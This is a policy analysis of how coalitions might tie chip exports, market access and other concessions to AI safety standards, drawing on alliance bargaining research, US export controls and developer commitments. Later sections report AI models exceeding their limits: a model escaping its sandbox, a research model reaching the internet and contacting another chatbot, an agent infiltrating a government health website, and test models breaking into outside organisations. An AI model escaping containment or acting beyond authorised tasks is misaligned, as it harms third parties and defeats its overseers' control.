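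The dissertation goes too far in concluding that linkage should be useful in nearly any context because it worked for states that find it so hard to obtain credible promises. Buffer states are a hard case because they are in great danger, but they can easily tell when an ally fails to turn up. Their success with linkage is weak evidence that it would work where agreements are hard to enforce for other reasons.

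Allies also keep bargaining after they sign. *Linkage Diplomacy* (Davis 2008) follows economic and security bargaining between Britain and Japan during their alliance, from 1902 to 1923. A long case history like this covers only one pair of states, but it can show whether one ally later asked for more trade in return for the same protection, which a dataset that records alliances only at signing would miss.

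### What else decided whether talks succeeded

Trade plays a much smaller part in Poast's 2019 book, *Arguing About Alliances*. He argues that the outcome of alliance talks depends mainly on whether the parties have compatible war plans and whether they have attractive alternatives to an agreement. Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues review the book in *Roundtable XII-7* (2021), which includes a reply from Poast.

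The statistical part of the book covers negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European state and no more than five participants. All concerned a promise to fight, in defence or attack, and about half failed.

War plans are compatible when the parties agree on whom they might have to fight, where and how. Poast measures agreement on whom to fight by the share of the parties' rivals they have in common. If two states have five rivals between them and share two, the score is 0.4. He also compares their military doctrines. A party's alternative to an agreement could be another ally, fighting alone, or leaving someone else to deal with the threat. In his statistics, a party has an alternative if it already has an ally outside the talks.

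Alliance talks usually succeed if the parties' war plans are compatible, whatever alternatives they have to an agreement. Those alternatives matter a great deal when the plans are incompatible. Britain and Germany failed to agree on an alliance in 1901. Their plans differed, and Britain could avoid commitments in Europe and look to Japan in Asia. The founders of NATO also disagreed about war plans in 1948 and 1949, but they compromised.

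The reviewers questioned how Poast sorted these cases. Tongfi Kim noted that Poast checked whether every party had an attractive alternative in the case studies, but whether any party had one in the statistics. The NATO talks should have been among the least likely to succeed under the statistical rule, because some participants had other allies. Leeds thought researchers could measure alternatives better, for instance by comparing a state's own strength with its enemy's.

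Linkage fits most naturally in talks where the parties' plans differ but at least one of them badly needs an agreement. Leeds observed that a state with poor alternatives may offer trade, aid or arms to win over a partner with better ones. Scott Wolford, another reviewer, pointed out that the needier state has reason to hide its need, because a believable threat to walk away can persuade the others to compromise.

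Wolford thought that governments would be more honest about their war plans, since a state that pretends to agree with its partners may end up with a treaty it regrets. Kim was less sure, and suspected that Pakistan had played down its focus on India when it joined American-led pacts against communism in the 1950s. A government desperate for an alliance may propose something close to what its partner wants, so that the two appear to agree more than they do.

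Kim also argued that some alliances are about much more than fighting. Japan's 1951 security treaty with the United States is an example of linkage, because the two countries negotiated it during the American occupation and tied it to the end of the occupation. Japan also had military reasons to want the alliance, but it could hardly bargain over war plans. Poast accepted that states join alliances for many reasons, but maintained that the parties would not sign a military pact unless at least one of them wanted protection from a threat.

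Some alliances collapsed soon after they were agreed. Kim found three such alliances among the seven negotiations most likely to succeed according to Poast's statistics. Saxony and Hanover joined a defence pact with Prussia in May 1849 and left it in October. Bulgaria allied with Serbia and Greece in 1912 and was at war with both by the following summer.

### How well the comparison fits AI

The alliance evidence is most relevant to bargains among a few governments. The book's limit of five participants would cover a deal between the United States and China, or a small founding group for a club of states. It would exclude the 20 countries that signed the Call for Control, and companies as well as governments signed the Paris declaration. Linkage is also harder to arrange in a larger group, because someone has to find a concession that each reluctant member wants.

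Allies usually promise to act together against someone else, and they can withhold their protection from states that do not join. A safety standard instead requires members to restrain their own developers, and much of the benefit goes to outsiders. States are therefore probably more tempted to leave the work to others than they were in most of the alliances Poast studied.

The nearest equivalent to a war plan would be a shared view of which AI dangers matter and what to do when they appear, which governments do not yet have. In the game with eight players, a government that believes each adoption brings it a benefit of 4 will adopt the standard in return for a concession worth a little more than 6. If it believes the benefit is only 1, the concession has to be worth more than 9. Linkage can still work when governments disagree about the benefit, but a larger disagreement requires a larger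 concession.

Bargaining is also harder for rivals because each may see the other as the main danger. Allies can agree to prepare for the same enemy, but the United States and China would first have to agree that an uncontrolled AI model threatens them both.

Urgency may matter as much as agreement. Leeds wrote in the roundtable that some alliances apply only to one threat or one place, and Kim cited her research showing that alliances formed in response to a particular crisis have become less common compared with standing alliances meant to deter any attacker. A government that fears invasion next year has a reason to accept an imperfect bargain now. Few governments feel that kind of urgency about AI, although a serious accident could change this quickly. If only some governments felt it, they would probably be the ones who had to make concessions.

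*Arguing About Alliances* also covers only negotiations over an obligation to fight. Leeds asked whether negotiations that end in a promise to consult should count as successes or failures. The same question applies to the channel that the United States and China have set up for AI incidents. The channel has some value, but neither country has promised to restrain a developer, so counting it as a success for linkage would be misleading.

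Secrecy will make AI bargains hard to study. During the Obama administration, American diplomats told Slovenia to accept a prisoner from Guantánamo Bay if it wanted a meeting with the president. The exchange never took place, and the public learned of the offer from diplomatic cables. American and Chinese officials could also link a concession on tariffs to one on safety without anyone else knowing. Researchers would then be unaware of some offers, as Poast was, and so would a government trying to learn from other countries' failures.

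AI developers can break a promise without anyone noticing, and this is the hardest difference from alliances to overcome. An ally can't hide that it failed to help during an invasion, but a developer can skip a safety test on an internal model and its own government may never find out. In the earlier example of linked agreements, a government would gain 10 by cheating on a safety standard and could lose trade and safety benefits worth 14. That loss is enough to deter cheating if its partners are certain to catch it. If they have an even chance of catching it, the expected loss is only 7, so the government cheats. The chance of detection would have to exceed about 71 percent for the linked agreements to hold.

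Trade provisions may therefore be worth little without inspectors, incident reports or some other way to see what happens inside developers. But they could help secure that access. A government might let outside evaluators into its companies in exchange for tariff cuts, and its partners could easily see whether it had done so.

A government that joins an alliance mostly commits its own soldiers and money. When it signs an AI safety standard, most of the burden falls on companies that may not have taken part in the negotiations. It can pass a law to bind them, but they can lobby against the law, look for exceptions or move some of their work abroad. There is some evidence that trade concessions can change what happens inside a country. The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton found in 2005 that governments respected human rights more when trade agreements made concessions depend on it.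 But she studied how governments behave, and a government usually has more control over its own police than over a company that trains models.

Other groups can help a government keep its developers to the bargain. Boram Lee argues in *Organizing for Issue Linkage* that these groups rely on international organisations to gather information about compliance and to help them mobilise when a government fails to act. An environmental group can use such information to press for enforcement of a pollution clause. Consumer and safety groups would need similar information about AI, and they would not get it from a report that only the developer and its regulator can read.

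Who receives the concession also matters. In the earlier exchange between countries A and B, B gained 7 from access to chips and lost 4 by adopting the standard. If the chips go to B's telephone companies and banks, its frontier developer loses 4 and gets nothing, so it will fight the agreement. If the developer receives at least 4 of the 7 as chips for its own data centres, it has no reason to fight the agreement. Chips suit this purpose unusually well because the companies that would have to obey the standard are among the biggest buyers.

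## Whether coalitions control what developers need

An offer of chips gives a coalition leverage only if its members can also withhold the chips and the developer cannot get equally good ones elsewhere. The same goes for electricity, rented computing power and customers. As with a trade penalty, the members must be willing to bear the losses that withholding causes them.

Whether export controls help a coalition also depends on which developers it wants to influence. They can put pressure on a Chinese developer, but they do not apply to what an American company buys at home. The US government would need a different kind of law to make OpenAI or Anthropic test a model.

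### Who makes an advanced chip

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. The American company Nvidia designs the H200, a powerful chip for training and running models, and TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan, as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes. TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, adds that Japan supplies vital equipment and materials and that South Korea dominates advanced memory. It also cites International Energy Agency data showing that China is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 percent.

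| Step | Strongest position |
|---|---|
| Refining minerals | China |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands |
| Other equipment and materials | Japan and the United States |
| Advanced memory | South Korea |
| Chip design | United States |
| Manufacture | Taiwan |

Any of these places could disrupt production, so a coalition that withholds chips from China has to expect China to withhold minerals. China has already banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, though it later suspended the ban. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026.

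The United States has control beyond its share of manufacturing because it claims authority over many foreign goods made with American technology. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a December 2024 rule that extended this authority to more foreign-made items and tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. Washington can therefore restrict some sales by foreign companies without their governments' agreement, though those governments can make enforcement much easier or harder.

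### How Japan and the Netherlands joined the controls

The United States first acted alone. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. American equipment makers then risked losing business to Dutch and Japanese competitors, whose machines China could have used to keep building chip factories.

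Japan introduced its own restrictions on chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September. In October the American bureau revised its rules in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the bureau added equipment, apparently to match the Japanese and Dutch lists. The revised rules also made licences easier to get for some products that faced foreign competition, since refusing to sell a product achieves little if the buyer can get it from another country.

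This is good evidence that a very small coalition can control an essential input. The three governments aligned their rules within a year, without a treaty, because so few countries make the machines. But they did so to slow China's military modernisation, and none of them asked a chipmaker's customers to test an AI model. The Dutch and Japanese governments might be less willing to give up sales for a safety standard, especially if American developers did not have to follow it.

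Withholding chipmaking machines also works slowly, because a factory that already has its equipment can keep making chips for years, although it will need spare parts and maintenance.

### The rule that tied chips to security

The Biden administration came closest to offering access to chips in exchange for compliance with part of a safety standard. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a tiered system with 18 countries in the top tier. Data-centre operators could get approval to receive chips if they met conditions on security and access, and the rule capped the number of chips some of them could receive in each country.

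The rule also controlled exports of the weights of advanced models, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so protecting the weights serves safety as well as commercial interests. But the rule did not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities or to delay its release.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. It is therefore unknown whether foreign data centres would have accepted the security conditions in return for chips. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. That complaint is a warning for anyone designing a club with several classes of member, since the lower tiers included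 some countries that Washington wanted as partners.

### What Washington asked for in return for the H200

President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. The Commerce Department followed in January 2026 with a rule that replaced a presumption of refusal with a review of each application. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the conditions:

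- Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- China and Macau could receive at most half as many chips as Nvidia shipped to American customers for use at home.
- Chinese buyers had to follow export-compliance procedures and screen their own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to check the chips' performance and security.
- The United States would charge a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the country.

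The government asked for money and protection of its own supply, but none of these conditions concerns how a buyer tests, secures or releases its models. The government apparently also wanted to slow China's efforts to make its own chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials seem to have concluded that selling China an older chip could do this. That strategy could help a safety coalition too, because a country that keeps buying the chips would still lose something if sales stopped.

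Beijing was wary of that dependence. By May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). One source said buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Nvidia later earned $2.4 billion in China from the H200 and related chips in the quarter ending 25 October. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, but in November around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in.

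Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments, but gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the H200 was by then two generations behind the company's best chips. Washington has never approved Blackwell, the generation in between, for sale to China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested it might do so in two or three years, once Blackwell chips were no longer the most advanced.

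In the earlier example of two countries trading a standard for chips, access was worth 7 to the buyer. Alibaba or ByteDance might well value access that highly. The Chinese government seems to value it much less, and only the government can promise to regulate China's developers. An offer of H200s would therefore probably not have persuaded it to adopt a safety standard in 2026, although an offer of a better chip might have.

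The US government has bargained with export controls before. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their majority-owned subsidiaries, then suspended the extension from 10 November as part of a trade deal with China, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *BIS's 50% Affiliates Rule* (2025). It could therefore, in principle, also ease controls in exchange for a safety standard, but not controls it has already given up for a trade concession.

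### What Pax Silica covers

Pax Silica is an American-led coalition that tries to secure the supplies AI depends on, from minerals to data centres. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026, and The Standard counts 26 in November. The European Commission signed for the European Union in June.

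In principle, the Pax Silica coalition could withhold more from a developer than any other coalition could. The *Pax Silica Declaration* recognises that "trustworthy systems are essential", which could be a starting point for a safety standard. So far, however, the coalition's members have favoured pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Thirty-five countries committed to this approach in a separate statement in June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads the initiative, said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026).

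Ten members went further on 15 November by signing the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the official text, which defines the "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" that members want to protect. The declaration contains no safety standard for models, does not mention testing, incident reports or conditions for release, and does not say that a member would lose anything by ignoring it. It also creates no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export rules, as 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) points out.

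The signatories plan five working groups:

1. Pro-innovation policy frameworks.
2. Adoption of AI in key sectors.
3. Cooperation across the supply chain.
4. Safe harbours and security hubs for supply chains.
5. AI security and resilience.

The fifth group could take up part of a safety standard. For example, if members agreed on how to protect model weights from theft, they could ask for that protection before approving a large shipment of chips. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) says participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, and that the Emirati delegate talked to a cybersecurity company about securing models. Anyone proposing to restrict releases would have to contend with the first group.

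Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had also signed the Call for Control, which asks for mandatory testing, in September, but they evidently did not make testing a condition of joining the supply-chain agreement two months later. The ten also did not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, two of the places that matter most to chip production. Taiwan is only a guest of Pax Silica, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. Anews reported that the Netherlands was expected to sign the following week with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission.

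Members did not get much in return either. The day after the signing, the Commerce Department released new chip controls that affected three of America's nine partners. Advanced chips bound for Singapore and the United Arab Emirates would need a licence, with exceptions for some buyers. Israeli chip designers could not qualify for the easier treatment given to designers in many allied countries. If membership does not guarantee access to chips, it is a weak reward, and members lose little by being expelled.

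### Computing power for rent

The bureau that issued the earlier controls also issued the November rule, which took effect on the 19th. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been able to rent them from data centres abroad. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Each company approved in May to buy H200s could have bought 100 times that number.

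The rule applies even when the customer who signs the contract is training a model on behalf of a Chinese company, and operators cannot avoid it by splitting the work between linked sites. If a data centre will not explain how it checks its customers, the supplier must assume the worst. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also reports that the rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and removed its control on model weights.

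Controlling cloud services is in some ways more effective than controlling chips, because a cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that even chips already in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the operator starts renting them to a restricted company. Once a data centre has to know who is training a large model, a government could also ask it to confirm that the developer has passed the tests required by a safety standard. The rule is concerned with where the customer's owners are based and does not require this confirmation.

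Withholding chips also costs the seller less when other buyers are waiting. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the bank Jefferies that the new rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia replied that it expected no effect on its revenue because it already had more orders than it could fill. If Nvidia is right, a threat to withhold chips is credible while the shortage lasts, but it would become less credible if demand fell and Nvidia needed the lost customers back.

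### Sites and electricity

A country that hosts data centres controls the land, the building permits and the connection to the power grid. It has little leverage before construction begins, because a developer that dislikes its conditions can build elsewhere. It has more leverage afterwards, because the developer cannot move a power station or a hall full of cooling equipment. But a government that uses this leverage to impose new conditions may deter future investors.

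Host countries such as Singapore, Malaysia and their neighbours could do better by agreeing on the same conditions. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures would help a regulator notice an unusually large training run. But even a united group of hosts would struggle to influence American developers, which can build data centres at home.

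A host can also make itself more attractive to developers. A parliamentary committee in Australia found that frontier developers see the country's copyright arrangements as a barrier to training models there. If Australia changed those arrangements, it could offer the change only to developers that accepted its safety rules. The government has not proposed this.

### What the European Union and Australia can demand

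Coalitions can use access to their markets to impose standards on American developers without Washington's consent. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

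These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and tell a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model, have it withdrawn from the market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models already on sale before August 2025 comply.

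The Act does not make a developer wait for official approval before release. Suppose the Union required two months of outside testing first. Suppose also that a developer earns $30 billion a year, a fifth of it in the Union, and that its new model would raise sales by a quarter.

| What the developer does | Cost |
|---|---|
| Delays the model only in the Union | $0.25 billion |
| Pays a fine of 3 percent of its revenue | $0.9 billion |
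| Delays the model everywhere | $1.25 billion |
| Leaves the Union | $6 billion a year |

The developer in this example would accept a delay in Europe, where waiting would cost it less than the fine. It would delay the model worldwide to avoid losing the whole European market, but not to avoid a fine. The European Union therefore has enough leverage in principle to affect releases elsewhere. To use it, the Union would have to be willing to take away a product that European hospitals and companies relied on, and to risk retaliation from Washington. The example also leaves out the customers that the developer could lose to rivals during a worldwide delay, which would make the developer harder to persuade.

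European rules can affect other countries even without a delay. A developer that has tested a model for Europe already knows the results when it sells the model in Brazil. Tests and incident reports spread more easily than delays because the developer pays for them only once.

A large gap remains in the regulation of models used inside companies. The Act's duties depend mainly on placing a model on the market, so a developer may be able to use a dangerous model for its own research without triggering them. Australia plans to regulate more of what happens inside companies. On 10 November 2026 its government announced mandatory rules for frontier developers that operate in the country, including security controls at every stage of development and deployment. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), developers would also have to manage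 serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with changes to the standards.

A new regulator would enforce the rules with "significant penalties". On the same day, the government released a review of how an OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian government health website, which helps explain why it wants rapid reports. But the government has not published a bill, a starting date or a definition of a frontier developer. It also has not decided whether it could use a company's own incident report against that company.

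Leaving Australia would cost a developer much less than leaving the Union. If the developer in the example earned 2 percent of its revenue there, it would lose $0.6 billion a year, which is less than the cost of one worldwide delay. The developer would probably still let in an evaluator to keep that revenue. Australia could gain leverage by adopting the same tests as the Union, so that developers faced one set of rules and risked losing both markets if they refused.

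Governments also buy AI models, and could refuse to buy untested ones. The best-known use of this purchasing power so far has worked against safety limits. The American government cut ties with Anthropic for keeping its restrictions on military use. A coalition's purchasing rules will do little if its largest buyer punishes developers for the conduct those rules are meant to reward.

### Ways around the levers

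Developers can publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. No government can then recall every copy. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a small data centre can do it while staying well below the limit in the November rule. Even the abandoned control on exporting weights did not apply to published weights.

A coalition therefore has to act before a developer publishes. Controls on chips and cloud services can work at that stage because they affect training. Market rules can work then only if the developer has customers to lose, and a Chinese company that gives its models away may have few European customers.

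Moving work abroad is less of a problem for the American controls because they follow the customer's headquarters, so a Chinese company gains nothing by renting chips in Brazil instead of Malaysia. But the controls do not stop American companies from moving. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that chips for American-owned recipients in five newly restricted countries, including Brazil and Malaysia, need no licence if the recipients report every month. A coalition could similarly apply a safety standard to a company and its chips wherever training takes place, so that developers could not escape the standard by moving.

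China's own chip production is the greatest threat to using chips as leverage. Nvidia once had about 95 percent of China's advanced chip market, and Tom's Hardware says it lost all of that share because of American restrictions before the H200 sales began. Chinese companies have since improved their own chips, although Huawei's Ascend 910C was still behind Nvidia's chips in late 2025. Beijing left the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong even though Chinese companies needed more computing power, which is a rough sign of how much it will give up to support domestic suppliers.

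Another explanation for Beijing's confidence is that it could turn away imported chips with little harm as long as Chinese companies could rent better ones in Southeast Asia. The November rule makes renting harder, so the next few months should show how much China still needs American hardware. If Beijing lets the stranded chips in, or asks for Blackwell chips in the trade talks, the coalition still has strong leverage. If it does neither and Chinese models keep improving, the coalition has probably lost most of that leverage.

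### Which coalition holds which lever

| Coalition | Main levers | Developers it can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Club of states that includes the United States | Chips, chipmaking machines, cloud services, large markets | Chinese developers, and American ones if Washington passes a law |
| Developers | Cloud services | Smaller companies that rent computing power |
| Middle powers | Market access, some chipmaking machines, sites | Any developer that earns a lot in their markets |
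| United States and China | Each government's law, American chips, Chinese minerals | Nearly all frontier developers |
| Universal body | Whatever its members lend it | None without their help |

The club of states would have by far the most to withhold from developers, but only if the United States were a member. Pax Silica already brings together most of the countries the club would need, but they lack a shared commitment to AI safety standards, since the US government, which leads Pax Silica, wants fewer rules for AI.

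Middle powers have a more drastic option than closing their markets. The Netherlands and Japan could refuse to supply chipmaking machines until the United States adopted a safety standard. This would eventually hurt every frontier developer, but it would also hurt ASML and its Japanese counterparts and provoke the United States, which provides military protection to both countries. Washington would have good reason to doubt that they would follow through. Market rules are more realistic, and the European Union could start with the powers it already has.

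Google, Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, and rent computing power to other companies. They could require customers that train large models to pass a common safety test. Adopting this condition separately would be legally safer, because an agreement to refuse service to a competitor could break antitrust law. The three companies could not use the condition against one another, because each has its own data centres.

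The US and Chinese governments can directly regulate most frontier developers, because each can order the companies in its own country to follow a standard. Chips and minerals would matter only as bargaining terms to persuade the other government to do the same. A United Nations body could not order either government to act, but it could give the European Union and Australia a common test that they could require in their markets.

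## Whether developers have borne costs under shared commitments

Even a coalition that controls chips or a large market needs developers to do things they would rather avoid. Signing a commitment requires almost no sacrifice, so a list of signatories is weak evidence that developers are willing to do these things. Their actions after signing are better evidence, and have taken three forms: publishing safety policies, letting outsiders inspect their work, and giving up time or revenue.

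Shared commitments differ greatly in what they cost developers. A few employees can write a policy in a few weeks, but a developer that allows inspections accepts that the inspector may publish something embarrassing. Delay probably accounts for most of the cost of adopting the standard in the eight-player game, which is set at 10.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that Britain later added more companies, most recently in February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

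Each company promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its models and, according to Longterm Wiki, had to define thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable. Total Telecom reported that the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks. Keeping that promise could require a company to give up a product. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them, so a company that sets them high enough doesn't have to give up anything.

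By late 2025, twelve companies, none of them Chinese, had published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice from every other framework would have scored 52 percent, so much of the shortfall was shared by all twelve.

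*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked companies' public disclosures for evidence of what they had done, using a detailed rubric based on eight commitments. The White House (2024) had obtained these commitments from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple a year later. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

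A zero here may mean that a company has poor security, or that it has good security and does not disclose it. Public documents are not enough to tell which is true, or whether a company is withholding information for sensible reasons or because it has something to hide.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety policy, first adopted in 2023, went further than the Seoul text by committing the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A new version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

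The old promise also had an exception. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without them. The reasoning is that if a rival has already released something equally dangerous, a company that holds back loses customers without reducing the danger much.

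A promise to pause regardless of what rivals do also gives them no reason to pause, because they benefit from it whether or not they pause too. If rivals win the paused company's customers, the promise becomes harder to keep as they catch up, which is probably when a pause would matter most.

Making the promise depend on rivals can solve this if the condition is well chosen. Suppose two developers are level, and each promises to pause only when it has a significant lead. Neither will pause. If each instead promises to pause for as long as the other does, both can pause, provided that each can check on the other. Anthropic's new policy is closer to the promise based on a lead, and it makes a pause likely only when the company would lose little by pausing.

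Anthropic kept the less expensive commitments. It still publishes reports on the risks of its models, and outsiders review some of them.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers did give up time in 2026, and Anthropic was one of them, about six months after it dropped its promise.

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice. In August it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the decision to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment where developers run tests. OpenAI also moved resources into safety work.

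Then in September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet and contact another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its training environments. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet.

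According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and intends to continue until it has adequate safeguards. This may cost more than the 11 days did, because models that will later work online have to learn from simulated websites, which OpenAI has to build and maintain.

| Step | What it followed | Required by a shared agreement? |
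|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks, August | Escape from a sandbox and the attack on Hugging Face | No |
| Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and pauses higher-risk training environments for several weeks, August | Its models' break-ins at other organisations during tests | No |
| OpenAI stops training its most capable models for 11 days, September | A research model's contact with an outside chatbot | No |
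| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks | No |

The shelved release, which Reuters reported citing The Wall Street Journal, probably cost the most revenue. It is also the only one of the four that followed a test rather than an incident outside the company's control. It fits what the Seoul signatories promised, but nothing suggests that the Seoul text prompted it.

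These decisions count against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a developer to stop, since OpenAI stopped twice without waiting for anyone. But it had strong reasons of its own to stop, because a company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general said were 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Continuing to train in an insecure environment could have caused more.

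The eight-player game leaves out what a developer itself loses in an accident. If a developer would lose 7 from a visible accident that pausing would prevent, it gains by pausing even when nobody else does. It has much less reason to pause to prevent accidents that mostly harm strangers or that nobody can trace. The pauses are therefore good evidence that developers will stop to repair a fault that has already embarrassed them, but weak evidence that they would wait several months at a rival's request.

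### The White House Accord

In the spring of 2026, the Trump administration tried to secure time for the government to review frontier models before release. A draft order gave the government 90 days with each model, but the version Trump signed gave it 30, after pushback from industry that included the investor David Sacks, according to PPC Land. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump had called off an earlier signing because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. A developer that already spends a month on its own tests could let the government work alongside it without delaying the release.

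The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, does not ask for time. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. The single page sets out four layers of control:

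1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports.

None of these layers obliges a company to delay a model, and each company designs its own controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary. No court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

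The companies met administration officials on 3 December and accepted some deadlines. CNA reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, but the companies will only "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then. Deadlines make a broken promise easier to spot, but a company could meet all of these without changing how it trains or releases a model.

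### Evaluators inside the developers

Developers have a poor early record of allowing outside inspection. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By the following April, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

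Later voluntary reviews gave evaluators more access. The non-profit evaluator METR examined an Anthropic risk report in 2025 and says it received unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

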